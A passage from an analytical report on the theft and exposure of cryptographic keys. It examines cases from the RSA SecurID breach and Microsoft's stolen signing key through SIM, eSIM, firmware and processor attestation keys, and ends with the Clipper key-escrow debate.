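RSA was at the time the security division of EMC, a data-storage company. Its SecurID tokens displayed a six-digit code that changed at short intervals, and employees typed the code in when they logged on to their company's network. Course slides from Boston University describe the calculation. Each token has its own random 128-bit seed, which the factory loads, and computes

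code = H(seed, time, serial number)

where H is a function that nobody can run backwards from the code to the seed. A thief who has the seed and the serial number can therefore produce the right code at any moment without touching the token. The thief still has to find out which employee carries it and to get hold of that person's user name and PIN or password.

RSA had the seeds because it made the tokens. The customer's login server needs the same seed as the token, so the maker must hold a copy until it has supplied both. The tokens would still work if the maker then deleted its copy, but keeping it is convenient if a customer loses its own file.

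On 17 March 2011 RSA announced that an intruder had extracted "certain information" about SecurID. In an open letter, RSA told customers it was confident that the information would not allow a successful direct attack on them, but conceded that it could weaken their protection "as part of a broader attack". The letter did not mention seeds. According to the Boston University slides, outside experts had proposed that the intruder took the seeds, the source code, or a master key from which RSA generated seeds. Losing a master key would have been the worst of these because the thief could recalculate the seeds of every token made from it, as with the diversified Ki values described above.

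In June, RSA was still not saying what the intruder had taken, according to Channel Insider's *RSA to Reissue SecurID Tokens*. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government report, states as fact that the thief stole the secret keys used to generate SecurID codes. The Board was not investigating RSA and gives no evidence for the statement, but RSA's decision to reissue tokens supports it, because new tokens are a remedy for stolen keys and would do little about stolen source code.

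RSA's customers had about 40 million tokens in 30,000 organisations (SiliconANGLE, 2011), but the intruder seems to have wanted very few of them. On 2 June RSA confirmed that someone had used information from the March theft in an attempted attack on Lockheed Martin, a large American defence contractor (ITPro, *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks*, 2011). Art Coviello, RSA's executive chairman, wrote that the thief had most likely been after defence secrets. In October he told a committee of the US House of Representatives that this was the only follow-on attack RSA knew of, and that the target had reported it as unsuccessful (Coviello, *Written Testimony*, 2011).

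General Keith Alexander, head of US Cyber Command, told a Senate committee in March 2012 that China was responsible for the RSA theft. Breaking Defense's *China Attacked Internet Security Company RSA* (2012) quotes him as dating the theft to early March and describing the loss as some of RSA's "underlying software", which is less precise than the Board's description. He did not publish his evidence.

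RSA detected its breach fastest of the three victims. Coviello testified that the company discovered the attack while it was in progress, and if Alexander's date is right, RSA told the public at most about two weeks later. CRN's *RSA SecureID Breach Costs EMC $66 Million* reports EMC's claim that it alerted customers within hours, presumably of establishing the loss. But customers could not judge whether their tokens were still safe without knowing what the thief had, as the security analyst Richard Stiennon complained in Dark Reading's *RSA Offers SecurID Token Replacement For Customers In Wake Of Lockheed Hack*. He added that RSA had been "banking on" the theft not being a targeted attack.

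RSA made its general offer of replacement tokens in early June, about eleven weeks after it announced the breach and only after the attempted intrusion at Lockheed Martin. Its letter limited new tokens to customers whose main concern was protecting intellectual property and corporate networks. In Fox News' *SecurIDs Come Under Siege*, Coviello described a broader offer of replacement tokens or security monitoring to "virtually every customer we have". Lockheed Martin alone replaced 45,000 tokens.

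EMC's *Form 10-Q* for the second quarter of 2011, a report to American financial regulators, records a charge of $66.3 million for the expanded customer programme. EMC gave no figure for the first quarter, when it also paused SecurID shipments to secure its systems, but RSA's gross margin allows a rough estimate. The margin fell from 68.4 per cent in the first half of 2010 to 43.8 per cent in the first half of 2011, which EMC blamed on the cost of helping customers. On revenue of $370.4 million, the fall comes to about $91 million, which leaves about $25 million for the first quarter. The total is a little over two dollars for each token in use. That sum also had to cover monitoring, so most customers probably kept their existing tokens. It excludes what customers spent distributing new tokens to their staff.

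### Microsoft and a key from 2016

When somebody logs in to a Microsoft service, the company's identity system issues a signed piece of data that other Microsoft servers accept as proof of who the user is. Engineers also call this a token, but it is software. Anyone with the signing key can create a token for any user without the user's password.

In May and June 2023 an intruder used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read mail at 22 organisations and in 503 linked individual accounts. Microsoft calls the intruder Storm-0558, and the Cyber Safety Review Board reports an assessment that the group spies for China. The victims included the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the American ambassador in Beijing. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, shortly before the secretary of state was due to visit China.

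Microsoft created this login signing key for consumer accounts in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. But it changed its consumer keys by hand, and it stopped changing them altogether after one such change contributed to a large outage. Nothing alerted staff to the age of the keys still in force, so the key was still valid seven years after its creation, although Microsoft no longer used it for signing.

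A consumer key should not have opened government mailboxes, but Microsoft's mail system accepted a pass signed with either a consumer or a business key. At customers' request, Microsoft had begun to publish both kinds of signing key through one common service, without adequately updating the software libraries that check signatures. Together, the key and this flaw gave access to essentially any mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, anywhere in the world. A signing key can therefore give much more access than its owner intended, depending on what the checking software accepts.

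Storm-0558 used only a small part of that access. Microsoft believes the group chose its targets selectively to reduce the risk of detection, so the number of mailboxes it opened is a poor measure of the key's value.

The State Department, not Microsoft, noticed the intrusion. The department paid for a premium licence that included a log of every access to a mailbox, and its analysts had written their own alert for unusual entries, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi". The alert had produced false alarms before, but the analysts investigated on 15 and 16 June and called Microsoft. The forged signatures were mathematically valid, so the mail servers accepted them, but an unfamiliar pattern of access gave the intruder away. Most of the victims did not have this log. Microsoft could switch it on for them but could not recover records from the period of the theft.

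Microsoft at first assumed that the intruder had stolen passwords or compromised a device. On its early advice, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting victims' phones and other devices, which turned out to be irrelevant. On 26 June Microsoft found that its own key had signed the authentication tokens the intruder used.

The misuse had by then lasted at least a month. Storm-0558 was reading mail by mid-May and may have started earlier, since the relevant logs normally go back only 30 days. Nobody has established how long the theft itself went undetected. The Board concluded that Microsoft did not know how or when the group had obtained the key, and had no logs that could show it. The company considered 46 hypotheses, ranging from an insider at the key's creation to a quantum computer able to break the cryptography, and was still investigating them nine months after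 the discovery.

In September 2023 Microsoft published a blog post saying that the key had most probably leaked when a signing system crashed in 2021 and left a copy of it in a diagnostic file. According to the post, the file then moved to a less protected network, where Storm-0558 had taken over an engineer's account. Soon afterwards Microsoft realised that it had never found a diagnostic file containing the key. It told the Board this in November but corrected the post only on 12 March 2024, after the Board had asked about it repeatedly. Its leading hypothesis remained that some operational error had let the key out and that the group had found it through the engineer's account.

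Storm-0558 did break into Microsoft's corporate network in 2021. Microsoft had bought Affirmed Networks in 2020 and given an Affirmed engineer access to the network without noticing that the group already controlled the engineer's computer. Once inside, the group looked for documents about login systems. If it took the key then, the theft went unnoticed for about two years.

Google's threat analysts have linked at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 to the group behind the RSA theft and Operation Aurora, a series of break-ins at Google and other American companies in 2009. This link is an industry assessment, and the Board's report does not include the evidence for it. If it is correct, one group has spent more than a decade going after keys that many organisations rely on at once. Investigators found that the Aurora group had tried to learn which engineers wrote the login code and where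 companies kept the keys for it. GCHQ took a similar approach to Gemalto, starting with employees who had access to the key systems.

Microsoft invalidated the stolen key on 24 June, eight days after the State Department's call and two days before it understood the key's role. The Board does not explain this sequence. By 3 July Microsoft had also repaired the faulty check and replaced its other signing keys. Storm-0558 turned to phishing almost immediately, which suggests that the remedy worked. Microsoft's own systems no longer signed anything with the stolen key, which helped the investigators because every signature they found must have been the intruder's. The Board's report gives no figure for Microsoft's costs. Some of the expense fell on others, such as the FBI, which contacted the victims individually because some had taken Microsoft's warnings for spam.

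The Board recommended changing signing keys automatically and often, for example monthly, giving each customer a separate key, and storing keys in isolated systems. It also recommended keeping a database of every pass issued, so that a server can reject a validly signed pass that the company never issued. The Board acknowledged that this check does not work for outside services that rely on the cloud provider's logins. It also would not work for a chip that checks a signed licence offline.

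### SK Telecom and the subscriber records, 2025

SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator, reported in April 2025 that an intruder had been in its servers. A joint investigation led by the Ministry of Science and ICT published its final findings on 4 July. According to MLex's *South Korea holds SK Telecom liable for massive USIM data leak* (2025), the breach exposed 9.82 gigabytes of SIM-related data, with 25 types of data in nearly 27 million records. SC Media's *Almost 27M SK Telecom SIM records compromised* (2025) puts the number of stolen IMSIs at 26.69 million and attributes the excess over the company's roughly 25 million customers to SIMs in other connected devices.

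These summaries do not list every type of data stolen, but SK Telecom's response strongly suggests that the secret keys were included. An IMSI alone is not enough to copy a SIM, so if the company had lost only identifiers, it would have had little reason to offer every customer a new card or to discuss cloned phones. SK Telecom had a legitimate reason to hold the keys, since an operator cannot authenticate a phone without its Ki. However, the ministry faulted the way the company kept its data, citing poor password management, a lack of encryption and a failure to deal properly with earlier incidents.

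The intruder had got in almost four years before the findings, using login credentials that the company stored unencrypted. Lee (2025), in *South Korea faults SK Telecom in historic breach, orders security overhaul*, adds that the ministry criticised missed alerts. Korea JoongAng Daily's *SKT ordered to waive termination fees over data breach* (2025) dates the break-in to August 2021, three years and eight months before the company reported the breach. The delay in reporting the theft itself may be shorter, because the intruder may have copied the records some time after breaking in. In May the investigators had traced the earliest malware only to June 2022 and could rule out leaks only from December 2024 onwards. They did not know whether data had left in the two and a half years between those dates.

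The ministry's team inspected all 42,605 of SK Telecom's servers and found 33 types of malicious code on 28 of them, according to Lokmat Times' *SK Telecom to be fined for late data breach report*. One type was BPFDoor, a hidden back door for Linux computers. The reports on the findings do not name a culprit.

According to The Korea Times (2025), SK Telecom said in May that "cloning a phone is virtually impossible" and that its fraud-detection system was blocking every attempt to connect from a cloned phone. Even if both claims are true, they cover only attackers who connect to the network. Like Gemalto's reply in 2015, they don't address passive listening, which would probably interest an intelligence service more than cloning.

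Customers could get a free replacement SIM from 28 April at the operator's shops and airport kiosks. U.S. Forces Korea (2025) urged its people to get one and to book ahead to avoid delays. The ministry warned that criminals were exploiting the offer by sending fraudulent messages about "free SIM replacement". At 100,000 cards a day, replacing the SIMs of 25 million customers would take more than eight months.

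The ministry found that SK Telecom had broken its duty to customers. The company waived cancellation fees for those who left between 19 April and 14 July, and its chief executive, Ryu Young-sang, accepted the findings at a press conference, according to The Korea Times (2025). The ministry fined the company 30 million won, about $22,000, according to *Inside the SK Telecom Data Breach*, a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird. This is less than a tenth of a cent per customer. The fine is not the full cost of the breach, because a separate regulator handles penalties under South Korea's data-protection law and the company also has to pay for the new cards.

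### Replacing a token, a card, a server key and a chip

| Key | Time from theft to discovery | What had to change | Speed of replacement | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA's token seeds | Attack discovered in progress, by RSA's account | Tokens in the hands of customers' employees | General offer about 11 weeks after disclosure | $66.3 million in one quarter, with earlier costs on top |
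| Microsoft's signing key | Unknown; about a month from the first known misuse | Settings and software on servers | 8 days from the first warning to invalidation | None |
| SK Telecom's subscriber keys | Up to 3 years and 8 months | A SIM card or eSIM profile for each customer | Offer within weeks of discovery; months to complete | The ministry's fine only |

Microsoft replaced the key quickly because it ran most of the machines that checked the signatures, and because no legitimate login depended on the key any more. Invalidating a key in daily use is harder. Microsoft had stopped changing its consumer keys because a change had helped to cause an outage.

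Seeds and SIM keys are slower to replace because each one is stored in an object that somebody carries. The old tokens and cards keep working during the replacement, so the company can spread it over months, but each one remains exposed until the customer exchanges it. A new SIM card also does not protect calls that an eavesdropper has already recorded.

A public key fixed in a chip's silicon has the disadvantages of both Microsoft's key and SIM cards. One theft of the matching private key gives the thief power over every device that accepts its signatures, and the remedy has to reach every one of those devices. A SIM is a cheap card that its owner can change in a minute, but a processor may be soldered to a board inside a machine that costs far more than the chip. If the maker has not built in room for a second key, the only full remedy is a new chip. The fixed key then cannot be changed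 monthly, and the owner can apply the Board's advice only to other keys that the fixed key authenticates.

If the fixed key were a governance root, both honest users and the thief would depend on it. If the authority told chips to reject the stolen key before they had accepted a new one, it would cut off every lawful licence. Unlike Microsoft, it would have to choose between stopping everybody's computing and leaving the thief's licences valid for longer.

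### Thefts that nobody investigates

Investigations cover only thefts that somebody has noticed, so the evidence leaves out undetected ones. Coviello cited a 2011 study by the telecoms company Verizon in which the victim learned of the breach from outsiders in 86 per cent of cases. Other victims presumably never found out.

The measured delays before discovery are biased downwards, since thefts that are still secret are not in the sample. The bias is greatest for keys that a thief can use undetected. A forged login pass leaves an entry in a log, and a false SecurID code has to be typed into a login page, but a stolen Ki may leave no sign after it is copied. No breach investigation uncovered GCHQ's collection of SIM keys from email, which became public only through a leak. Three cases also cannot give a rate, because nobody knows how many thefts there were or how many attempts failed.

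Breached companies also supply much of the evidence about their own breaches, and they have reasons to make the loss look small. IEEE Spectrum's *RSA Tries to Quell Customer Anger by Offering New Security Tokens* was openly sarcastic about Coviello's assurance that the attempt on Lockheed Martin did not reflect a new weakness in SecurID. Microsoft told the Board that the errors in its blog post were "not material". SK Telecom reported its breach late and then broke an order to preserve forensic data. The ministry planned to refer the company for criminal investigation for breaking the order.

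Government investigators can correct some of this, but they depend on the victim's records. The Cyber Safety Review Board praised Microsoft's cooperation, and many of the footnotes about the key in its report cite a meeting with the company. Admissions that hurt the company making them deserve more trust than reassurances. Microsoft's admission that it could not say how it lost the key is therefore the most valuable fact in that case.

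Published attributions have a political bias too. Governments accuse their rivals more readily than their allies or themselves, and the Dutch government responded to the Gemalto affair by reassuring the public. The breach record therefore contains two attributions to China and none to Britain, although the best-documented programme of key theft was British.

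## Studies of keys in shipped devices and in the laboratory

Outside researchers can work from the devices, without waiting for a company to notice a theft. Some collect public keys or firmware files in bulk and look for signs that a maker mishandled the private keys, which tests whether makers do what they say. Others buy a device and try to extract its key in a laboratory, which tests whether a thief could get the key without targeting the maker.

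### Estonian identity cards

Estonia's identity card has a chip that holds private keys, and people use these keys to log in to public services, sign documents and vote online. Gemalto made the cards until the end of 2018. Its contract required each chip to generate its own private keys and never release them.

Parsovs (2020), in *Estonian Electronic Identity Card*, checked this without opening a card. Estonia keeps a public repository of the cards' certificates, which link each holder to a public key. In the RSA system the public key contains a number

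n = p × q

where p and q are large secret primes that the chip should have picked at random. Two chips doing this properly will practically never pick the same primes, so the same n on two cards means that both hold the same private key. Parsovs found several such cases, in cards belonging to different people, who could therefore impersonate each other. Some machine outside the chips must have made the key and written it to more than one card.

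A separate manufacturing flaw had corrupted n in some certificates. A corrupted n is usually no longer the product of two large primes, so it can be easy to factor, and in one case the error made it possible to recover the whole private key.

Duplicate keys expose only a few cards, so the Estonian company Cybernetica, working with University of Tartu researchers, used statistics to look for the rest. Chips and programs choose primes in slightly different ways, which leaves a pattern in the public keys. According to Postimees' *New ID-card fault could have been intentional*, the analysis found 74,581 cards whose keys were almost certainly generated outside the chip. All had been renewed at a police service point. An official notice, ID.ee's *The PBGB will replace nearly 12,500 ID-cards*, adds that cards renewed from a home computer were unaffected, so the fault lay in the equipment at the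 service points. Estonian officials said Gemalto had set up that equipment. Arne Ansper of Cybernetica thought the motive was probably speed, since a chip can take minutes to generate a key and people were queuing.

Parsovs reported the problem to Estonia's Information System Authority in February 2017. The authority doubted him at first and then had to deal with an unrelated flaw in the cards' chips, so the public learned of the problem he had reported only in May 2018. The police cancelled the certificates from 1 June and replaced most of the cards under warranty. The remedy worked, but only about 12,500 of the cards, or one-sixth, were still valid by then. The rest had gone out of use with their keys still trusted.

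The police demanded €152 million from Gemalto, more than €2,000 for each affected card. ERR News' *PPA seeking €300,000 from Gemalto* distinguishes this from a much smaller claim over Gemalto's failure to report the unrelated chip flaw in about 750,000 cards. Gemalto (2018) replied that it had not breached its obligations and that the sum was "totally out of proportion" to what the police had offered to accept in settlement talks. It later announced its own claim against the police. Its 2018 reply did not explain how two chips could have generated the same key, so its denial is unconvincing.

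Gemalto generated keys for Estonian identity cards off-chip from July 2012 to July 2017, so it was still doing this in February 2015, when it assured the public that its SIM keys were safe. Identity cards and SIM cards are different products, and nothing links the two practices. But the Estonian case is direct evidence that Gemalto's account of its key handling could be wrong for years without its customer knowing.

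Audits did not catch Gemalto's breach. In an article for the University of Tartu, Harrik reports Parsovs's view that certification of the cards had been "just a formality" and that auditing could not detect this kind of misconduct. Margus Arm, of the Information System Authority, answered that an audit checks whether a process meets its requirements and cannot find faults in the requirements themselves. His point is fair in general but a poor defence here, because the requirement was sound and Gemalto's machines did not meet it. Parsovs would prefer a design that stays secure even if the manufacturer is malicious.

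Nobody knows whether anyone copied the keys while they were outside the chips. The authorities knew of no misuse and declared all past signatures, including votes, legally valid, but a signature made with a copied key would look the same as the cardholder's. Ansper said he did not know whether any investigation could establish a theft.

Parsovs could do this study because the cards use public-key cryptography and Estonia publishes the public keys. Nobody outside the industry could repeat it on SIM cards, because Ki has no public half, so a researcher could not detect a card maker that generated Ki values badly or kept copies. The record is incomplete even in Estonia. Harrik reports that in 2012 the authorities found a flaw in the chips of all cards issued in 2011 and decided to hide the details, which Parsovs still could not obtain nine years later.

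Thales, the French group that has since taken over Gemalto, won the contract for Estonia's newest cards. Thales' *Estonia Raises the Bar for Secure Digital Identity in Europe* advertises that the state can update the software of cards already issued, so fixing a new flaw need not require replacing them. But whoever can authorise those updates has power over every card, which gives attackers a reason to steal that authority.

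### PKfail

When a modern PC starts, a feature called Secure Boot checks the signatures on the first software to load. The private half of its top key, the Platform Key, authorises changes to a second set of keys, and those authorise changes to the lists of software that the computer accepts and refuses. Anyone who has the private Platform Key and access to the machine can add their own code to the accepted list, and that code will run before the operating system does.

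Each computer maker is supposed to create its own Platform Key. The start-up software usually comes from a specialist supplier, such as AMI, with a test key already in place. *PKfail*, published in July 2024 by the firmware-security company Binarly, showed that makers often shipped computers without replacing the test key. TechSpot reported that some of the certificates carried the words "DO NOT TRUST".

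Binarly noticed the first suspicious key while adding Secure Boot checks to its own product. It then searched its collection of tens of thousands of firmware files, released by all the major makers over a decade. Candid.Technology reports that more than 10 per cent of the files contained an untrusted Platform Key. There were 22 different keys in almost 900 device models, and the files dated from May 2012 to June 2024. This does not mean that one computer in ten was affected, because popular and obscure models count alike in such a collection.

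For most of the 22 keys, the study shows only that several companies relied on a secret none of them owned. One key was certainly exposed. Schneier (2024), in *Compromising the Secure Boot Process*, quotes a press report that its private half had been in a public code repository, protected by a four-character password. Binarly found it there in January 2023 while investigating something else. Anyone could have copied the file before then without leaving a trace on the computers that trust the key.

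The exposed key was also the most common one in firmware that people later submitted for checking, according to Binarly's *PKfail* (2024). The submissions contained four test keys that the first search had missed, and 61 files with a test key from another supplier, Insyde. Some submissions came from cash machines, payment terminals and voting machines.

Owners can change the Platform Key because the computer stores it in rewritable memory. Binarly advised them to install new firmware or replace the keys themselves. However, no higher key can revoke a Platform Key on all computers at once. Each maker has to issue an update for each model and each owner has to install it, so a twelve-year-old machine may never be updated.

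### The MSI leak

In 2023 criminals broke into the Taiwanese computer maker MSI and published the stolen data when they did not get the ransom they demanded. Binarly searched the leaked source code and found private firmware-signing keys for 57 MSI products and private Intel Boot Guard keys for 116 products (Help Net Security, *MSI's firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked*). Boot Guard protects an even earlier stage of start-up. Binarly (2025) gave similar totals.

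With a firmware-signing key, an attacker could make a malicious update that MSI's own update tool would install. Alex Matrosov, Binarly's chief executive, described this danger in TechRadar's *Intel investigating BootGuard security key leak following MSI hack*. Boot Guard is meant to stop such firmware from running even if someone gets it onto the machine, but a thief with both the firmware-signing and Boot Guard keys could get past both checks.

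Boot Guard was also much harder to repair because it relies on a fingerprint of the public key fixed in the hardware. In Decipher's *Intel BootGuard Firmware Signing Keys Found in MSI Data Leak*, Matrosov said such keys are "very hard to revoke or change". MSI could issue new firmware, but an affected machine would still accept anything signed with the stolen key.

Matrosov, Binarly's chief executive, claimed that the leak affected the whole Intel ecosystem, but Intel told BleepingComputer that the computer maker generates its own Boot Guard keys and that these were "not Intel signing keys". Intel was right about this, so those keys affect only MSI's machines. The leak also contained a more powerful key, which can open up a machine's low-level functions for debugging, and Binarly found that devices from HP, Lenovo and three other companies relied on it too. Binarly (2023) was more cautious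 about this key, saying that it might be a leftover from development and that finished hardware should reject it. The danger to other makers therefore depends on whether their production machines reject the key.

MSI had kept signing keys where an intruder who stole source code could get them too. If the keys had been in a hardware security module, they would not have been in the stolen files. In March 2025 a researcher alerted Binarly to a possible leak of Boot Guard keys from another manufacturer, the laptop maker Clevo, in a package of firmware updates. In *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*, Matrosov and Pagani (2025) treat these cases as a recurring pattern.

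The public knows about MSI's keys because extortionists had a reason to publish them. A spy who found the same files would have kept the theft secret, and MSI's customers would still trust the keys.

### Kigen's eSIM chips

Kigen supplies software for eSIM chips. Before a server sends one of these chips a subscription, called a profile, the chip presents a certificate to show that it is a genuine, approved product. The server then encrypts the profile, which includes the secret key K, for that chip.

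In March 2025 the Polish laboratory Security Explorations extracted the private key and certificate of one Kigen chip. Its *eSIM security* reports using the certificate to download profiles in readable form from nine operators, including AT&T, Vodafone, Orange, China Mobile and T-Mobile. Those operators had no connection with the chip, but their servers trusted any chip with a valid certificate, so one extraction removed a protection that all nine relied on. The number of subscribers at risk depends on what else a server requires before it releases a profile.

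Kigen confirmed the finding within three days and paid the laboratory a $30,000 bounty, according to The Hacker News' *eSIM Vulnerability* (2025). The company traced the weakness to a standard test profile that the GSMA specifies for checking devices. As with PKfail, something meant for testing had reached products in use, in this case a profile with publicly known keys. Kigen's *Security Bulletin KGNSB-07-2025* (2025) argues that most eSIM chips are not vulnerable, because many cannot be forced into test mode or do not contain the known keys. Kigen changed its software, and in June the GSMA published a new version of the test profile. The GSMA told the researcher that it had made the keys confidential and different for each profile.

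The laboratory was not satisfied, and in a later message Adam Gowdiak wrote that another version of Kigen's card had related faults and that he could not get the company to confirm this. He suggested that customers ask Kigen for a list of every secret or shared key embedded in its software, particularly those the customers do not control. Customers would have had little reason to ask before the research, and they cannot independently check the answer.

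Kigen's patch makes it harder to extract more keys, but it does not invalidate any already stolen. A stolen certificate keeps working until its issuer revokes it and the operators' servers check for the revocation. The issuer must first know which certificate was stolen, and a thief would not have sent Kigen proof of the theft.

### Attestation keys from server processors

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, in which they recovered secrets from Intel's and AMD's trusted execution environments (TEEs). A TEE is the protected area of a processor that is supposed to hide a customer's data even from the owner of the machine. The researchers said in a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2025) that in some cases the secrets included attestation keys from "fully updated machines in trusted status", where a customer's check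 would have found nothing wrong.

TEE.fail requires physical access to the server, but the equipment is cheap. It works on current machines, while Battering RAM and WireTap, two attacks published shortly before, worked only on machines with an older type of memory.

An attestation key belongs to one processor, but customers usually ask only for proof that they are dealing with a genuine, up-to-date processor. Anyone holding a single extracted key can give that proof from an unprotected machine and then read whatever the customer sends. The researchers also used keys extracted from another manufacturer's processors to defeat the equivalent protection on Nvidia's graphics processors, without stealing a key from Nvidia. AI work could then run unprotected while the customer's checks still passed. Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* quotes a press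 report that cloud services, finance and defence contractors rely on these protections.

Neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue a fix, according to SC Media. Their position is consistent, since manufacturers have never promised that commercial products of this kind would resist someone with physical access, as Bellemare had noted a year earlier. But a promise that excludes the person who has the machine is of little use to a customer who uses attestation because they distrust that person.

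A maker can revoke one processor's key if it learns that someone has extracted it. The owner could then buy another processor and repeat the attack. The researchers showed that extraction was possible but cannot tell whether anyone had done it before them.

### Extraction from a device and theft from its maker

Whether a thief needs the maker depends mostly on how many devices the thief has to open. Suppose that extracting the key from one device costs c, and that breaking into the maker costs F. For N devices,

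cost of extraction = N × c

cost of theft from the maker = F

The second cost does not depend on N. A SIM card's Ki gives a thief access to one subscription, so N is the number of people whose calls the thief wants. Extracting as many Somali keys as GCHQ took would have required getting hold of tens of thousands of cards, one by one, without their owners noticing. Better tamper resistance in the cards would not have protected those keys, because GCHQ took them from email.

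For a key that verifiers accept from any genuine device, N falls to one. One Kigen chip was enough for nine operators, and one processor is enough to deceive any customer who will accept an Intel processor of that type. The thief can buy the device and work on it in private, without having to break into a company network or avoid security staff. Even a key unique to one device can therefore be used to deceive many verifiers if they check only that the device is genuine. If verifiers instead require a particular, known device, a stolen key can impersonate only that device, but they then need a trustworthy list of devices.

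A thief who could either extract secrets from a device or steal them from its maker would still have reasons to prefer the maker. The issuer can revoke a single extracted certificate. But the key that signs such certificates would let the thief create new ones, and the issuer would have to find and reject each of them or replace its own key and every certificate under it. Bellemare separately lists the assumptions that nobody learned the secret during manufacture and that nobody can extract it cheaply afterwards. Estonia's cards failed the first because their keys had existed outside the chips, although Cybernetica considered the cards themselves safe from hacking.

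A firmware-signing key or a governance root cannot be extracted from a shipped device, because the device does not contain the private half. A thief has to steal it from whoever holds it. In MSI's case, the criminals found the private key among the source code.

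## The key-escrow record: the Clipper chip and the arguments since

In key escrow, a third party keeps copies of the keys to other people's encrypted calls, messages or devices and hands them over when the law allows. The US government's Clipper chip, announced in 1993, is the nearest precedent for an official key to every device. Its designers published an unusually full account of how they would put the keys into the chips.

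### How the Clipper chip worked

In 1992 AT&T developed a fairly inexpensive device that strongly encrypted phone calls. It alarmed the NSA and the FBI, according to an article by the journalist Steven Levy on Columbia Engineering's website. The Clinton administration responded on 16 April 1993 by announcing a chip that would give callers strong encryption and give police with a warrant a way around it. An NSA official had been working on the idea since the late 1980s. Using the chip was voluntary.

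Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, explained the design three days later, using information from the NSA, the FBI and the standards agency NIST. According to *The Clipper Chip* (Denning, 1993), each chip held a secret encryption algorithm called Skipjack, a serial number N, an 80-bit unit key U that was different in every chip, and an 80-bit family key F that was the same in all of them.

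Two phones first agreed on a session key K for the call. Each chip encrypted the caller's voice with K and also sent a short extra block for the police:

block = E[ E[K; U] + N ; F ]

Here E[x; k] means x encrypted under the key k, and the plus sign means the chip put the two items side by side. Police who had tapped the line would decrypt the outer layer with F and read the serial number. They would then obtain U for that chip, use it to recover K, and decrypt the call. With the family key alone, a thief could have learned only which chips were in use. A unit key opened every call its chip ever made, including calls recorded earlier, because U never changed.

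Two escrow agents each kept half of every unit key:

U = U1 ⊕ U2

Either half alone looks like a random number and gives no information about U.

The company Mykotronx programmed the chips in a vault, about 300 at a time. In Denning's description, an agent from each escrow agency typed a secret 80-bit seed, S1 or S2, into a laptop. The laptop padded each serial number to 64 bits in three different ways and computed from each padded version N′

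R = E[ D[ E[N′; S1]; S2]; S1]

where D is decryption. It joined the three results, took the first 80 bits as U1 and the next 80 as U2, and wrote three floppy disks. The agents took away a disk of halves each, and the third disk, which held the complete unit keys, went into the programming machine. Afterwards the staff erased everything, and they might destroy the laptop as well.

Splitting the keys protected them only after they left the vault. During the session, complete keys for the whole batch existed in one room on the chip programmer's premises. The seeds were as sensitive as the master keys used to derive diversified Ki values, since a thief who knew the method could recalculate every key in the batch from the seeds.

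The system the government built was more careful. In *Key Escrowing Today* (September 1994), Denning and Smid name the escrow agents as NIST and a division of the Treasury. A workstation now mixed the seeds with what the officers typed during the session, so the seeds alone no longer gave the keys. It also encrypted the key halves under a key that both agents had contributed to, so neither agent could read even its own half. If an agent's only officer in the vault had to leave, everybody had to leave. Two officers from each agency then carried the disks in numbered, tamper-evident packages back to safes with two locks. However, a copy of each half of the family key reached the facility by overnight mail when it opened.

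Miles Smid managed the escrow programme and Denning had been one of its outside reviewers, so they were well informed but hardly neutral. They listed the safeguards but said they were not assessing how well these would work. Nobody had tested the safeguards in practice either, because the escrow agents had not yet released a key for a real wiretap.

### Why the government gave up

According to Crypto Museum, AT&T's telephone device was the only product that contained the Clipper chip, which was defunct by 1996. Critics had asked why foreign customers would buy equipment that the American government could listen to, and why criminals would not use something else. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a cryptographer at Bell Labs, showed that users could keep the encryption while defeating the government's access.

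Levy thinks Blaze's discovery killed the chip. The wider push for escrow lasted until 2000, and a group of its opponents later attributed its end to industry pressure during the dotcom boom and resistance from some American allies. Neither explanation involves a stolen key, and no source reports a theft from the escrow agents. With only one Clipper product on the market, the keys they held may never have been worth stealing. Clipper is therefore good evidence that people will avoid a device to which officials hold a key, but it doesn't show how long such a key would stay secret.

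### The experts' argument and its premises

Eleven cryptographers and security specialists set out the technical case against escrow in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997). The report covered any system that gives governments quick and secret access to encrypted data. When the FBI and the British government revived the demand for such access, all eleven and four new colleagues wrote *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). They argue that stored keys are a concentrated target, that access on a national scale needs many people and frequent use, and that one breach exposes every user at once.

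Stored keys are a concentrated target. The 1997 report warned that stealing an escrow agent's private key could open a wide range of communications. Every message would also have to carry a pointer to where its key was kept, which would show attackers where to go. This was a prediction, but by 2015 the group had examples. Chinese agents had broken into Google's database of surveillance targets. For ten months in 2004 and 2005, unknown people had used the police wiretapping function in a Vodafone switch to listen to about 100 senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister.

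Neither case involved an escrowed key, but together with the GCHQ papers, they are convincing evidence that spies look for places where access is concentrated.

The premise leaves out that one vault is easier to guard than a thousand offices. To use keys stolen from Clipper's escrow agents, a thief would have needed both agents' halves, the numbers to decrypt them, and recordings of the calls. The 1997 report replied that splitting a key at least doubles the agents' costs, and that the system that rejoins the halves is a new weak point. Clipper had this weakness, because complete keys existed in the programming vault and again in the police's decryption machine.

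**Large-scale access to escrowed keys involves many people and frequent requests.** The United States had more than 17,000 law enforcement agencies in 1997, and the government wanted escrow agents to answer requests within two hours, day and night. For each request, an agent would have to check the officer's identity, the court order, the target and the dates, then send the key securely. Anyone who stole an officer's signature key could use it to request other people's keys.

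The Clipper plans support this premise better than anything in the critics' papers. In the first version, officers carried disks by hand from the safes to the police. The planned final version, which aimed for decryption within two hours, would have stored the key halves on workstations and sent them electronically. Fewer people would have handled them, which may have reduced the danger from insiders, but the halves would have moved from a locked safe to a connected computer. In 2015, Abelson and colleagues concluded more generally that rapid access makes it impractical to keep keys offline or to split them.

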